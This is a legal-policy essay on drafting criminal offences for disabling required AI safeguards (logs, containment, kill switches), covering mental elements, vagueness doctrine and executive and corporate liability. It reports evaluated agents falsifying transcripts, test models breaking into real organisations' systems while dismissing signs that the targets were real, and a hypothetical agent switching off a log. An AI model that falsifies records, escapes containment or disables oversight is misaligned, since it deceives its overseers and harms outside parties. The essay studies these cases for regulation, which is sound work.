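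Models can also damage logs. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, investigated the incident for the AI evaluation organisation METR. They found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the evaluated transcripts, though only on a small scale. A falsified log can mislead an investigator as badly as a missing one, but if no person caused the falsification, there is nobody to convict. The AI Kill Switch Act deals with this separately, by requiring the company to report any incident in which a model subverts a monitoring or shutdown mechanism outside structured testing. A criminal offence should likewise apply only to a "person", but it should cover someone who tells a model to defeat a safeguard.

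In the same incident, OpenAI had software that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. For these tests, the monitoring counts as a safeguard that was never built, so its absence would be a violation only if the law required such monitoring for internal tests.

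OpenAI had also left off the protections that block customers' dangerous cyber requests. OpenAI (2026), the company's first statement on the incident, describes this as intentional, because the test was meant to measure what the models could do. This is the closest the incident comes to a person disabling a safeguard, but it still wouldn't fit the offence, since filters that refuse requests don't stop, record or confine a system, and a sensible law would permit some tests without them.

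The events before July are the hardest to classify. A team at OpenAI had noticed forbidden internet access in late May. In early July, the security team responded to a related problem with repairs, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. A ban on knowingly running a system with a disabled safeguard may not apply, because on OpenAI's account, the leaders who handled the July response didn't grasp the significance of what the other team had seen. Those who knew may have lacked the power to stop the tests. Wijk and colleagues did not check this account because confirming OpenAI's report was outside the scope of their investigation, so a prosecutor would need the company's internal messages.

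Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company told its Claude models that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that built the tests, the tests were misconfigured and the models did have access. The models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. No barrier blocked the models' access, and nobody had chosen to remove one.

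Anthropic later found a fourth incident with the same cause and revised its explanation. In July it had called the first three closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and dismissed evidence that their targets were real. A model can misuse a gap that people left, so one incident may belong in two categories. The model's conduct doesn't make the misconfiguration a crime, though. If an engineer had noticed the open connection and started the next test anyway, her legal position would be much worse, like that of a train driver who knows the deadman control is broken.

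### How much damage counts

Logs routinely lose a few records when machines crash or networks are overloaded. If the law prohibited any loss, large developers would break it every day. The usual fix is to require a "material" impairment, but unless the term is defined, jurors have to guess how much loss qualifies.

Suppose a model runs a million commands an hour, day and night, and the law requires a record of each one. In the first case, the share of commands recorded falls from 100 percent to 99.5 percent for an hour. In the second, it falls to 40 percent for 30 days.

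- First case: 0.005 × 1,000,000 × 1 hour = 5,000 missing records, equivalent to having no log for 18 seconds.
- Second case: 0.6 × 1,000,000 × 720 hours = 432 million missing records, equivalent to having no log for 18 days.

A workable rule might treat an impairment as material if the log loses more than 1 percent of the required records in any 30-day period, equivalent to a total outage of about seven hours. The loss in the first case is far below that threshold. In the second, the engineer who turned off her log for three weeks lost 70 percent of a month's records, which is far above it. The 1 percent figure is only an illustration, and a regulator should set the threshold after measuring how many records logs lose in normal operation.

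A percentage threshold doesn't work when the loss is selective. If an engineer turns off the log for ten minutes because she expects an agent to do something embarrassing, she loses about 0.02 percent of the month's records, but they are the ones an investigator would want. The statute should also treat a loss of any size as material if the person caused it because of what the log would have recorded. Motive is hard to prove, but the prosecutor would need to prove it only when the loss was small.

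Containment needs a different test, because one open connection can be enough for a break-in. The drafter could ask whether the change let the system reach any computer, network or tool outside the permitted ones. In its July report, Anthropic found break-ins in only six of the 141,006 test runs it had reviewed (about 0.004 percent), but those six affected three organisations. For a shutdown capability, the natural measure is how long it takes to stop every copy of the model, compared with a limit set by the regulator.

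#### Replacing one safeguard with another

An engineer who replaces a log with another that does the same job has not disabled a safeguard. The statute should make this explicit and set three conditions: the new log should be working before the old one stops, it should perform the required function at least as well, and the developer should update its register within a few days. Any gap between the two logs would count towards the 1 percent.

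A replacement safeguard does "the same job" only if it does what the law requires. If the law requires a record of every request, a developer that switches to recording half of them in more detail does not comply. A developer that thinks its new design is better can ask the regulator to approve it before making the change.

Developers could also send the same known requests to both logs and compare the records. Mines check methane monitors in roughly this way, using test gas, but the method wouldn't expose a log that behaves differently during a test, as Volkswagen's software did. At trial, once the accused has pointed to a replacement, the prosecutor should have to prove that it was inadequate. Otherwise an engineer could be convicted because she kept poor notes of an honest upgrade.

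### Whether to require danger

The next choice is whether the prosecutor must prove that disabling the safeguard put anyone in danger. The table compares the options, assuming that the engineer knew the law required her log.

| Design | What the prosecutor must prove besides the disabling and the mental element | The engineer whose log was off for three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| No danger element | Nothing | Guilty |
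| Concrete danger | That people faced a real danger at the time | Almost certainly not guilty |
| Harm as an aggravating result | Nothing for the basic offence; harm and its cause for a longer sentence | Guilty of the basic offence |

Italy's planned offences and China's article 134-1 both require concrete danger. This would be very hard to prove in a logging case, because the best evidence of it would have been in the missing log. The more completely someone disabled the log, the harder they would be to convict. Danger is easier to show when the safeguard is containment, because experts can establish which systems the model could reach and what it could do there.

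Requiring actual harm would make guilt depend heavily on luck. In Anthropic's tests, one model stopped attacking after it identified its target as real. When Anthropic reran the model from various points in the same episode, it usually continued, although the human mistake was the same. The company concedes that the original stop may have been "a lucky outcome".

Lawmakers may still want to require proof of harm. A California Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists amendments that limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm. That limit may be sensible in a reporting law, where it avoids paperwork about near misses, but in a tampering offence it would exclude most of the people the offence is meant to cover.

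The best design seems to be a basic offence that requires no proof of danger, plus an aggravated offence with a longer maximum sentence when the disabling causes death, serious injury or very large losses. In the United States, the prosecutor would have to prove that harm to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt, because it raises the maximum sentence. The aggravated offence would mostly apply to disabling containment or kill switches, since a missing log rarely causes an injury.

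A fair objection is that, without a danger element, the law will convict some people whose models could not have hurt anyone. Limiting the offence to powerful models, legally required safeguards and material impairments reduces the number of these convictions, and a two-year maximum limits the sentences. Someone who believes that prison should be only for people who cause harm or real danger will still think the offence goes too far.

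### Deploying without permission

Unauthorised deployment should be a separate offence, because a developer can deploy a forbidden model with every safeguard working. The prosecutor would need to show that the accused lacked a permission the law required or disobeyed an order. Few laws require permission yet, so early prosecutions would mostly involve disobeyed orders.

The word "deploy" causes most of the difficulty. If it means offering a model to customers, a developer can run its most dangerous model internally for years without deploying it. The model that did most to cause the Hugging Face break-in was one that OpenAI had built for internal research and never intended to release. The AI Kill Switch Act also leaves out anyone who offers a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, which could exempt an institute that gives a powerful model away. SB 53 is broader because,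 as DLA Piper notes, it requires a developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

If "deploy" meant running a model at all, developers could not test a model before getting permission, and a regulator could not see test results before granting it. A better definition would be using a system for any purpose other than training or controlled testing, whether its users are inside or outside the company. A company would then be deploying an unapproved model if its employees used it to write the company's software, or if the company let it run its servers. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, should also count, because anyone can then copy the model and the developer can't recall it.

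OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests were not deployments under this definition. The duty to contain a system must therefore also apply during training and testing, or the law would not cover the stage where containment failed in 2026.

Developers update models often, so a permission has to specify which version it covers and how large a change requires a new permission. The definition of "deploy" should also include continuing to provide a system after the permission has expired or the regulator has withdrawn it. Otherwise, a developer could argue that it deployed the model only once, on a day when it had permission.

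### What the vagueness doctrine demands

In the United States, a court can refuse to enforce a criminal law that is too vague. The Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025) traces the rule to the constitutional guarantee of due process. A criminal law must let ordinary people understand what it forbids, and it must give police and prosecutors enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. The Supreme Court considers the second requirement more important.

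Courts set a high bar for these challenges and usually ask only whether the law was vague *as applied* to the defendant. An engineer who set a required log to zero would have a weak argument even under a clumsy statute. The danger comes from cases at the edges, and several that the Congressional Research Service describes resemble problems in an AI offence:

- One law allowed people to possess machine guns "under the authority of" a police department. A court found it too vague to apply to a state police rifle instructor, who could not have known whether his supervisor's approval was enough. An AI law that forbids disabling a log "without authority" would put an engineer whose manager said yes in a similar position. The statute should specify that only the regulator, or a listed exception, can permit it.
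- A ban on drugs "substantially similar" to illegal ones failed where scientists disagreed about whether the substance was similar. An exception for "equivalent" safeguards could fail in the same way unless the law provides a way to measure equivalence.
- A ban on conduct that "interferes with" the use of a campground was too vague to apply to a man sitting naked outside his tent. That is a warning against copying "interfere with" from Britain's section 8.

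The Supreme Court has also struck down vague laws entirely, including a ban on any "unjust or unreasonable" charge for necessities. A law making it a crime to lack "reasonable safeguards" could fail for the same reason. In 2015 the Court struck down a sentencing rule for crimes that present "a serious potential risk" of injury. A danger element in an AI offence would be less vulnerable, because the jury would consider what the accused actually did, whereas the sentencing rule made judges imagine a typical version of a crime.

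It is hard to predict how a court would rule on a particular wording. Johnson (2023), a study of the vagueness doctrine, argues that the Supreme Court's stated test hardly explains the results of its cases. Courts also often rescue a vague law by reading it narrowly. According to Johnson (2024), each of the Supreme Court's last ten terms had offered at least one opportunity to do so. But courts cannot rescue a vague law by reading it more broadly. The Washington Legal Foundation (2019), a legal advocacy group, describes a case in which the government asked the Court to do this for a criminal law, and the Court refused. If a drafter leaves "safeguard" undefined, a court might limit it to something like an emergency stop button, and later courts could not be relied on to extend the term to logs.

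The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress use lists where it can and require proof of the defendant's state of mind. If the prosecutor must prove that an engineer knew the law required her log, the engineer can hardly claim that she had no warning. A knowledge requirement is less help in deciding which of many configuration changes to prosecute, so the offence would still need a register of protected controls and a numerical threshold.

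## Choosing the mental element

"Knowingly disables a required safeguard" looks like a single test. To convict the engineer who turned off the log, though, a prosecutor might have to prove up to four things about what she knew:

- that she was changing a live setting and not a test copy;
- that the setting controlled a safeguard the law required;
- that she had no permission to disable it;
- that her change would put somebody in danger.

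A developer who disables a log might know that the law required it but believe that the regulator had approved the change. The Model Penal Code would usually apply "knowingly" to every material element, but Congress never adopted the Code, so federal judges would have to decide which elements the word covers. A drafter can avoid that question by specifying a mental state for each element.

If the basic offence has no danger element, the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that she knew of any danger.

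### How courts fill the gaps

If a criminal statute doesn't mention intent, American judges don't assume that the legislature wanted to do without it. In the Supreme Court case *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap dealer collected spent bomb casings that had been rusting on an Air Force range for years. According to Quimbee's summary of the case, he sold them for an $84 profit, and prosecutors charged him with knowingly converting government property. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned the casings. The trial judge told the jury that the only question about intent was whether he meant to take them.

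In Morissette v. United States, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a scrap dealer who took spent bomb casings from a government bombing range, believing they had been abandoned. He had to know the facts that made the taking wrongful, including that the casings still belonged to someone. An engineer who deletes a log because she mistakenly believes a newer one has replaced it is in much the same position. She means to delete the log, but she doesn't know the fact that makes deleting it a crime.

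Courts are less protective of defendants when a law regulates something obviously dangerous. The main example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp.* (1971). A company shipped sulfuric acid and another corrosive acid without writing "Corrosive Liquid" on the shipping papers. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly violates any such regulation", and the trial judge dismissed the charge because it did not allege a knowing violation of the regulation.

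The Supreme Court reinstated it. To be guilty, the company had to know that it was shipping acid, and it would have had a defence if it honestly thought it was shipping distilled water. But it did not have to know about the labelling rule, because anyone who handles dangerous acids should expect regulation. The majority suggested that the answer might be different for pencils, dental floss or paper clips. Three justices dissented, arguing that "knowingly violates" the regulation required knowing about the regulation, as two federal appeals courts had already decided.

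It is debatable whether a log setting is like acid, which people should expect to be regulated, or like a paper clip, which they should not. A prosecutor would argue that everyone at a company building powerful AI expects the government to regulate the technology. The engineer would answer that she works with thousands of settings, that the law ignores nearly all of them, and that nothing about this one showed it was regulated. Both arguments have merit, and a drafter shouldn't leave a court to choose between them.

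*Staples v. United States* (1994) favours the engineer. Harold Staples owned a rifle that someone had altered so that it could fire automatically, which made it an unregistered machine gun. He said it had never fired automatically for him. The Supreme Court required proof that he knew about the features that made it a machine gun, because many Americans own guns innocently and the maximum sentence of ten years was severe for someone who didn't know what he had. Changing a log setting is also usually innocent, and a long maximum sentence would give courts another reason to require proof of knowledge. A drafter who wants an offence that is easy to prove may therefore have to accept a short maximum sentence.

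In *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), the Court considered what a defendant must know about his legal status. Hamid Rehaif came to the United States on a student visa and lost his right to stay after his university dismissed him for poor grades. He then went to a shooting range. The law bans people who are in the country unlawfully from possessing guns, and punishes anyone who "knowingly violates" the ban. The Court decided that prosecutors had to prove Rehaif knew he had a gun and knew he was in the country unlawfully, but not that he knew about the ban.

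The term "required safeguard" mixes fact and law. Under *Rehaif*'s reasoning, a prosecutor would have to show that an engineer who disabled a log knew the law required it, but not that she knew disabling it was a crime. However, the Court had read almost the same words, "knowingly violates", less favorably to the defendant in *International Minerals*, a case about shipping acid, which is a good reason to

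avoid them in a statute on AI safeguards.

#### Knowing that there was no permission

In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a defendant must know that he lacks permission. Two doctors had prescribed opioids and other controlled drugs in ways that prosecutors considered far outside normal medicine. The statute forbids distributing such drugs knowingly or intentionally "except as authorized", and doctors may prescribe them for legitimate medical purposes. The Court held that once a doctor produces evidence of authorisation, the prosecutor must prove that the doctor knew he was acting without it or intended to do so.

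An engineer could use the same reasoning if her manager told her that the regulator had agreed to a six-hour shutdown of the log. An honest belief would be enough even if it were unreasonable, although a jury would then be less likely to accept that she held it.

Other courts have been less forgiving. Carmichael criticises a federal appeals decision under the Clean Water Act, which punishes anyone who "knowingly violates" a condition of a pollution permit. Managers of a sewage plant in Hawaii had sludge pumped into the ocean and said they believed their permit allowed it. The court held that prosecutors didn't have to prove the managers knew they were breaching the permit. Judges who wanted a rehearing called it "a case of exceptional importance" but were outvoted. *Ruan* gives defendants a better argument today, though it concerned a different statute. An AI law that made it a crime to "knowingly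 violate" the terms of a licence would invite the same dispute.

### Acting wilfully, and choosing not to know

Some drafters use "wilfully" when they want something stricter than "knowingly". "Wilfully" usually requires a person to know that his conduct is unlawful, but not to know which law he is breaking. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had resold pistols in Brooklyn without a federal dealer's licence. He knew that he was breaking the law, but prosecutors had not shown that he knew of the licensing requirement.

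Under that reading, the engineer would be guilty if she thought "this must be illegal", but not if she thought only "this is against company policy". The Court has read "wilfully" more strictly for tax crimes, and once for a law on splitting up cash transactions, to require that the defendant knew of the particular duty. It did so because technical rules can catch people who mean no harm. Logging rules are technical too, so a defence lawyer would ask for the stricter reading. A statute can avoid the dispute by replacing "wilfully" with "knowing that the law requires the safeguard".

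Any knowledge requirement raises the problem of people who take care not to find out. The Supreme Court defined wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case that borrowed from criminal law. A Hong Kong company copied a deep fryer that it had bought outside the United States, where the fryer carried no American patent marking. It then hired a lawyer to look for patents that its fryer might infringe, and didn't tell him about the copying. The Court treated the company as knowing about the patent. It set two conditions:

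1. The person believes there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The person takes deliberate action to avoid learning of it.

The second condition goes beyond the Model Penal Code, which requires only awareness of a high probability that the fact exists. Suppose a manager strongly suspects that his team met Friday's deadline by switching off a log. If he tells them to leave logging out of their weekly report, he meets both conditions. If he never asks, he meets the Code's test but perhaps not the Court's. The statute should specify which test applies.

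Wilful blindness may come up more often as engineers hand work to AI agents. The mental elements of American hacking law assume human offenders, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) says no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system does the hacking.

A safeguard offence can avoid part of this problem by requiring proof only of what the human knew. Suppose an engineer tells a coding agent to make a service faster, and the agent turns off the log, which she didn't know it would do. If it had already done the same thing twice that month and she gave it the same instruction without adding a restriction, she was at least reckless. If she also told it not to list its changes, a jury could find that she was wilfully blind.

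### Six hours without a log

The table applies each mental standard to five versions of one event. In all five, an engineer makes a change that stops a required log for six hours, nobody gives permission, and nobody gets hurt. The table uses a hypothetical regulator-set threshold of half a percent, because six hours is about 0.8 percent of a 30-day month, just under the 1 percent threshold suggested above. It also applies the mental standard at the top of each column to every element.

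| What the engineer knew | Intent | Knowledge | Recklessness | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She turns off the required log so that nobody can see what an agent does overnight | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| She moves the model to faster machines, knowing that the required log won't work there until morning, though she would prefer that it did | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
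| She changes a setting that she thinks has a one-in-four chance of controlling a required log, and doesn't check | Not guilty | Not guilty | Probably guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty |
| It never occurs to her that the setting affects a required log, although there is a warning at the top of the file | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Possibly guilty | Guilty |
| She checks the company's register, which wrongly lists the setting as part of a test system | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |

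Some entries are uncertain because the Model Penal Code requires a gross deviation from the expected standard of behavior for both recklessness and negligence. Jurors could reasonably disagree about whether an engineer who overlooks a warning in a file she edits every day has deviated that far.

The answers in the intent column depend on what the statute requires the engineer to intend. The engineer who moves the model doesn't want the log to stop, so she doesn't intend to stop it. The engineer in the opening example did intend to disable the log, because turning it off was how she made the launch faster, even though she had nothing to hide. But if the offence required an intent *to conceal* something, only the engineer in the first row would be at serious risk of conviction.

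A small change of facts can also move someone up a row. If the engineer in the third version thinks the setting very probably controls a required log, and closes a warning window to avoid reading it, a jury could treat her as knowing that it does. If she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the setting controls the log, she has only taken a risk.

### The wording of the AI bills

None of the current bills addresses this engineer directly, but their wording can be compared by asking what each would make a prosecutor prove.

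According to Tom's Guide, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would punish people who "recklessly violate" it. If courts interpret that phrase as they did the statute in the acid case, prosecutors would have to show that a decision-maker was aware of a serious risk that a model had forbidden abilities and went ahead without justification. Recklessness suits a ban on abilities better than knowledge does, because nobody can be certain before training a model what it will be able to do. If the law required knowledge, an executive whose own testers had warned him could truthfully say that he didn't know. The announcement from Senator Sanders's office also mentions people who attempt to violate the ban. Criminal attempt usually requires intent, so prosecutors might have to prove more for an attempt than for the completed crime.

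Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, a prosecutor could prove that a developer "knew, or had reason to know", and would choose the second standard because it is easier to meet. "Had reason to know" is close to negligence. The prosecutor would have to show that the developer had information from which a reasonable company would have realised its agent could hack, and that it didn't build reasonable safeguards. Hawley had described a stricter test in late September, when he said prosecutors could charge companies that *know* their agents are capable of crime and fail to build safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

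According to MeriTalk's summary, the bill's test for operators is whether they knowingly run an agent "that recklessly causes" damage. Read literally, this wording requires the agent to be reckless, but courts have no established way to decide whether software is aware of a risk. The sponsors presumably mean that the operator must be reckless, and if the bill itself is worded this way, they should change it.

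The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) is the best drafted of the three on this point because it puts the mental state, "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact that", directly before the fact it governs. The prosecutor must show both that the chatbot did what the bill forbids and that the accused knew this or consciously ignored the possibility. The original version's "poses a risk" wording, combined with recklessness, would have covered people who ignored a risk that there was a risk, which includes almost anyone who has released a chatbot.

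A safeguard offence could copy the structure and forbid disabling a control "knowing that the law requires it".

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would instead use mental states to protect developers. A developer would not be liable for critical harms caused by its model if it didn't cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. That would protect a merely negligent developer, perhaps even from civil claims. A state that passed both this bill and a negligence-based safeguard offence could convict a company for a missing log without holding it liable for the critical harm that followed.

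### Which standard to choose

Strict liability is the easiest standard for prosecutors, who wouldn't have to read the engineer's messages or argue about her state of mind. It would also give companies a strong reason to protect every log, but the civil tier already serves that purpose. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor, urged Congress at a Senate hearing to adopt strict liability for AI developers. He also said the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws in some cases. He was discussing civil courts and tort law, so he probably didn't mean sending engineers to prison. In the last row of the table, strict liability would convict an engineer who did everything right. For offences in other statutes, the Model Penal Code downgrades such convictions to a "violation", which carries no prison term.

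People should read warnings, and a developer whose staff don't read them is dangerous. This is the case for negligence. But the remedy is usually better training, a clearer warning or a second reviewer, and only the company can provide those, so fining the company makes more sense than prosecuting the engineer in the fourth version.

Whether recklessness should be enough is harder to decide. The engineer in the third version knows she might be removing a check meant to protect other people, and she takes that risk to save herself a few minutes. Britain's section 8 punishes reckless interference with safety equipment, and the Model Penal Code uses recklessness when a statute doesn't name a mental state. Suspicion is also much easier to prove than knowledge.

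A recklessness standard that depends on awareness of risk can put careful engineers at greater legal risk than careless ones, because careful engineers notice more risks. Suppose an engineer writes in her change request that an edit "may affect audit logging", checks what she can, and goes ahead. A colleague makes the same edit without considering the risk. If the log fails, her note is evidence that she knew of the risk, while he can truthfully say he never thought of it. She may still be acquitted, because taking a known risk is not always reckless, but she would need a lawyer to make that argument. Engineers who hear about her case will probably stop writing such notes.

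Under a knowledge standard, her note would be weak evidence against her, because "may affect" does not show that she knew. The usual objection is that this standard rewards people for not looking. An engineer who never opens the register can't know what is in it, and a manager who discourages bad news will hear less of it.

Wilful blindness answers part of this objection. It covers a manager who tells his team to leave logging out of its reports, but not an engineer who is too busy or lazy to check. If many people stayed ignorant in that second way, the offence would be nearly useless.

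A better answer is for the regulator to require developers to label every registered safeguard in their configuration files, so that anyone who tries to change one sees a warning. People click through warnings without reading them, so the software could make the engineer type the safeguard's name before the change takes effect. She would then find it hard to claim that she didn't know it was a safeguard. A developer that failed to label its safeguards would owe a civil penalty, which gives it a reason to keep its staff informed.

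With labelling in place, the drafter can choose a standard for each element:

- **The change and its effect:** knowledge that the change will disable the control.
- **The legal requirement:** knowledge that the control is a required safeguard, but not that disabling it is a crime.
- **The lack of permission:** recklessness. Only the regulator or a listed exception can permit the change, so an engineer who suspects that she has no permission can ask for the approval in writing.
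- **The harm, in the aggravated offence:** recklessness, because a much longer sentence needs more justification than bad luck.

An honest engineer whose manager shows her a forged approval would not be guilty. She would probably be guilty if he told her "don't worry about the regulator" and she went ahead despite her doubts. The same standards could apply to unauthorised deployment, where the accused would have to know he was putting the system into use and be at least reckless about whether he had permission.

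### When an agency writes the rule

The scheme described above leaves a regulator to decide which events a log must record and how much loss is material. In the United States, that could bring the offence under Executive Order 14294, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The order concerns "criminal regulatory offenses", meaning federal regulations that the government can enforce with criminal penalties.

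The order asks agencies to publish a list of these offences, with the penalties and mental element for each, and to update it at least once a year. It strongly discourages prosecutions for offences that an agency has not listed. When an agency publishes a new rule that carries criminal penalties, it is supposed to identify the rule as criminal and state the mental element for each part of the offence. The order also disfavours strict liability. It directs criminal enforcement mainly at people who know what a regulation forbids and choose to break it, causing or risking substantial public harm.

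A knowledge-based offence fits this policy well. The order's factors for referring a case to prosecutors include the harm or risk, the possible gain to the offender, and whether the person had specialised knowledge of the industry. The last two would favour referring an engineer at a large AI developer, although prosecutors might hesitate over a harmless six-hour gap in a log. An offence that required only "reason to know" would fit the policy less well.

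The order might not apply. If Congress itself forbids disabling a registered safeguard, and the agency only fills in the technical details, prosecutors could argue they are enforcing a statute, not a regulation. The order also exempts the enforcement of laws and regulations related to national security or defence, and a government might put some AI containment rules in that category.

The order doesn't protect defendants much either. It instructs federal agencies but creates no rights that a defendant can enforce in court, and a later president can revoke it. Engineers therefore need the statute itself to set the mental element. If Congress leaves that to the agency, the agency could amend its rule to lower the standard from knowledge to negligence without another vote in Congress, unless a court held that the statute didn't allow it.

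## Deciding who can be charged

The engineer who turned off the log before the launch probably wasn't the only person involved. Suppose an executive promised customers the model by Friday, and a manager told the team to make it faster and suggested starting with the logging. The engineer turned off the log, a reviewer approved her edit, and the company launched on time. The engineer is the easiest to convict because the change history records her name, but she may have had the least say in the decision.

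If she knew that the law required the log, she committed the offence herself. To convict anyone else, a prosecutor needs a theory that connects that person to what she did.

Prosecutors would usually charge the reviewer and the manager as accomplices. US federal law treats anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a crime as if he had committed it. A reviewer has aided the crime if he recognises that the edit removes a required log and approves it anyway, but not if he reads only the words "performance fix" and doesn't know what he is approving. The manager is guilty if he asked for the log to be removed, knowing that the law required the log. If he asked only for speed, the prosecutor has to show that he knew it would come from removing the log, or deliberately avoided finding out.

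The executive is the hardest to prosecute, because setting a deadline is not a crime and she may never have heard of this log. After the Upper Big Branch explosion, the superintendent who had the methane monitor rewired got a longer sentence than the chief executive who had pushed for coal production.

### The executive who never saw the change

US food and drug law lets courts convict senior people without proof that they took part. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a manager can be guilty of a violation she had the power to prevent, even if she didn't know about it.

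The doctrine goes back to the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). A small company bought drugs from manufacturers, relabelled them and shipped them on, and some turned out to be adulterated or mislabelled. The jury couldn't agree about the company but convicted its president, Joseph Dotterweich, although nobody claimed that he knew about the shipments. The justices upheld the conviction by five votes to four, holding that everyone with "a responsible share" in the forbidden transaction commits the offence. They thought some hardship was inevitable and that Congress had chosen to place it on people who could at least find out what they were selling, rather than on a helpless public. They left it to prosecutors, judges and juries to decide which employees have a responsible share. Justice Frank Murphy objected that guilt is personal, and that Congress must speak clearly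 before a court convicts a man for something he neither did nor knew about.

The US Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975) set some limits. John Park ran Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. The next year, inspectors found rodents in Baltimore too. Park said that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". The Court upheld his conviction, for which he had paid $50 on each of five counts, but it also made clear that:

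- An officer's title isn't enough. The prosecutor must show that he had the authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and failed to.
- An officer may claim that he was "powerless". He has to produce some evidence of this, and the prosecutor must then prove his power beyond a reasonable doubt.
- A warning weakens the excuse of having delegated the work. Prosecutors could use the Philadelphia letter to show that Park already knew his system was failing.

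Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting, read the majority as requiring negligence and agreed with that requirement. But he objected that the trial judge had never explained it to the jurors and had in effect told them to find Park guilty if they decided that he was guilty.

The doctrine was easier to accept when the penalties were small fines. *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster* (2016), decided by the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Iowa, concerned prison sentences. Jack DeCoster owned an egg company in Iowa, and his son Peter ran its operations. In 2010, about 56,000 people fell ill with salmonella from contaminated eggs, by an official estimate. Both men pleaded guilty as responsible officers, and the government accepted that it had found nobody at the company who knew the eggs were contaminated. The trial judge fined each man $100,000 and sentenced him to three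 months in prison.

Business groups thought this deeply unfair. The US Chamber of Commerce's *United States v. DeCoster* summarises a coalition brief arguing that the Supreme Court had allowed fines in such cases but had never approved prison without proof of fault. The brief published by the Cato Institute (2015) warned that every executive could then fear prison for acts outside their control.

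The appeals court answered that the DeCosters were being punished for their own failures, not their staff's. Jack decided which barns to test, Peter coordinated much of the salmonella prevention, and both "knew or should have known" of the danger. One judge agreed only because he read *Park* as requiring negligence, and another would have ruled out prison. FDA Law Blog's *The Biggest Park Doctrine Ruling in Over 40 Years?* points out that all three judges seemed to think prison unconstitutional when an officer is liable only because of a subordinate's conduct. The full court declined to rehear the case, according to Katten's *DeCoster Rehearing Denied*.

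An AI executive could meet a duty like Park's if the law required a register of safeguards. She can't watch thousands of settings, but she can ask for a weekly report on the registered safeguards and act when one isn't working.

The penalty is a bigger obstacle. The Eighth Circuit upheld the DeCosters' sentences partly because the offence was a misdemeanour with a one-year maximum. It contrasted their case with another court's view that a felony carrying two years was not a "relatively small" penalty. Two years is also the maximum suggested above for people who knowingly disable a safeguard. Extending that offence to executives who should have known, but didn't, would invite a constitutional challenge.

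Executives who are merely negligent should therefore face a civil penalty or a ban from running an AI company. Those who knew that a safeguard was off would still commit the offence suggested above if they failed to restore it or stop the model in time. A report addressed to the executive by name would put them on notice, as the letter about the Philadelphia warehouse did for Park.

### When the company is guilty too

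In the United States, a company is usually guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of her job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The engineer's conviction would therefore normally be enough to convict her employer, even if company policy forbade what she did.

Deciding who can be charged is harder when nobody knew all the facts. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1st Cir. 1987), a customer visited the same branch 31 times, each time using several cheques to withdraw more than $10,000 in cash. The bank should have reported each withdrawal to the government but reported none. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". Under that instruction, the bank knew the reporting rule if one employee knew part of it, a second knew another part, and a third knew the rest.

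The bank objected that this instruction would convict it for poor internal communication. The appeals court approved the instruction because large companies routinely divide up knowledge. But the crime also required wilfulness, which prosecutors couldn't piece together from several employees. They had to prove either that some employee wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duty. They had evidence of both, including a teller's testimony that the head teller knew about the reporting duty but had once skipped a report because the man was "a good customer".

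Suppose the engineer knows that she has set a value to zero but not what it controls. A compliance officer knows that the value controls a required log, and a lawyer knows that the regulator hasn't approved any change. None of the three has committed the offence, but the collective-knowledge theory combines what they know and attributes it to their employer. If the statute uses the word "knowingly" and doesn't mention wilfulness, the company could be guilty. Not all courts accept this theory. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to add up employees' knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims, though that was a civil case.

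AI developers do divide knowledge this way, as OpenAI's teams did before the Hugging Face break-in. A fair rule would allow the company to be convicted only if one person knew all the facts, or if the company's ignorance came from flagrant indifference. Ordinary confusion between departments should fall under the civil tier.

In Britain, to convict a company, a prosecutor traditionally had to show that its "directing mind and will", in practice a board member, had committed the crime. A 2023 law relaxed this test for economic crimes. *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that section 250 of the new Act extends the relaxed test to every criminal offence from 29 June 2026. A company is now guilty if a senior manager commits an offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority.

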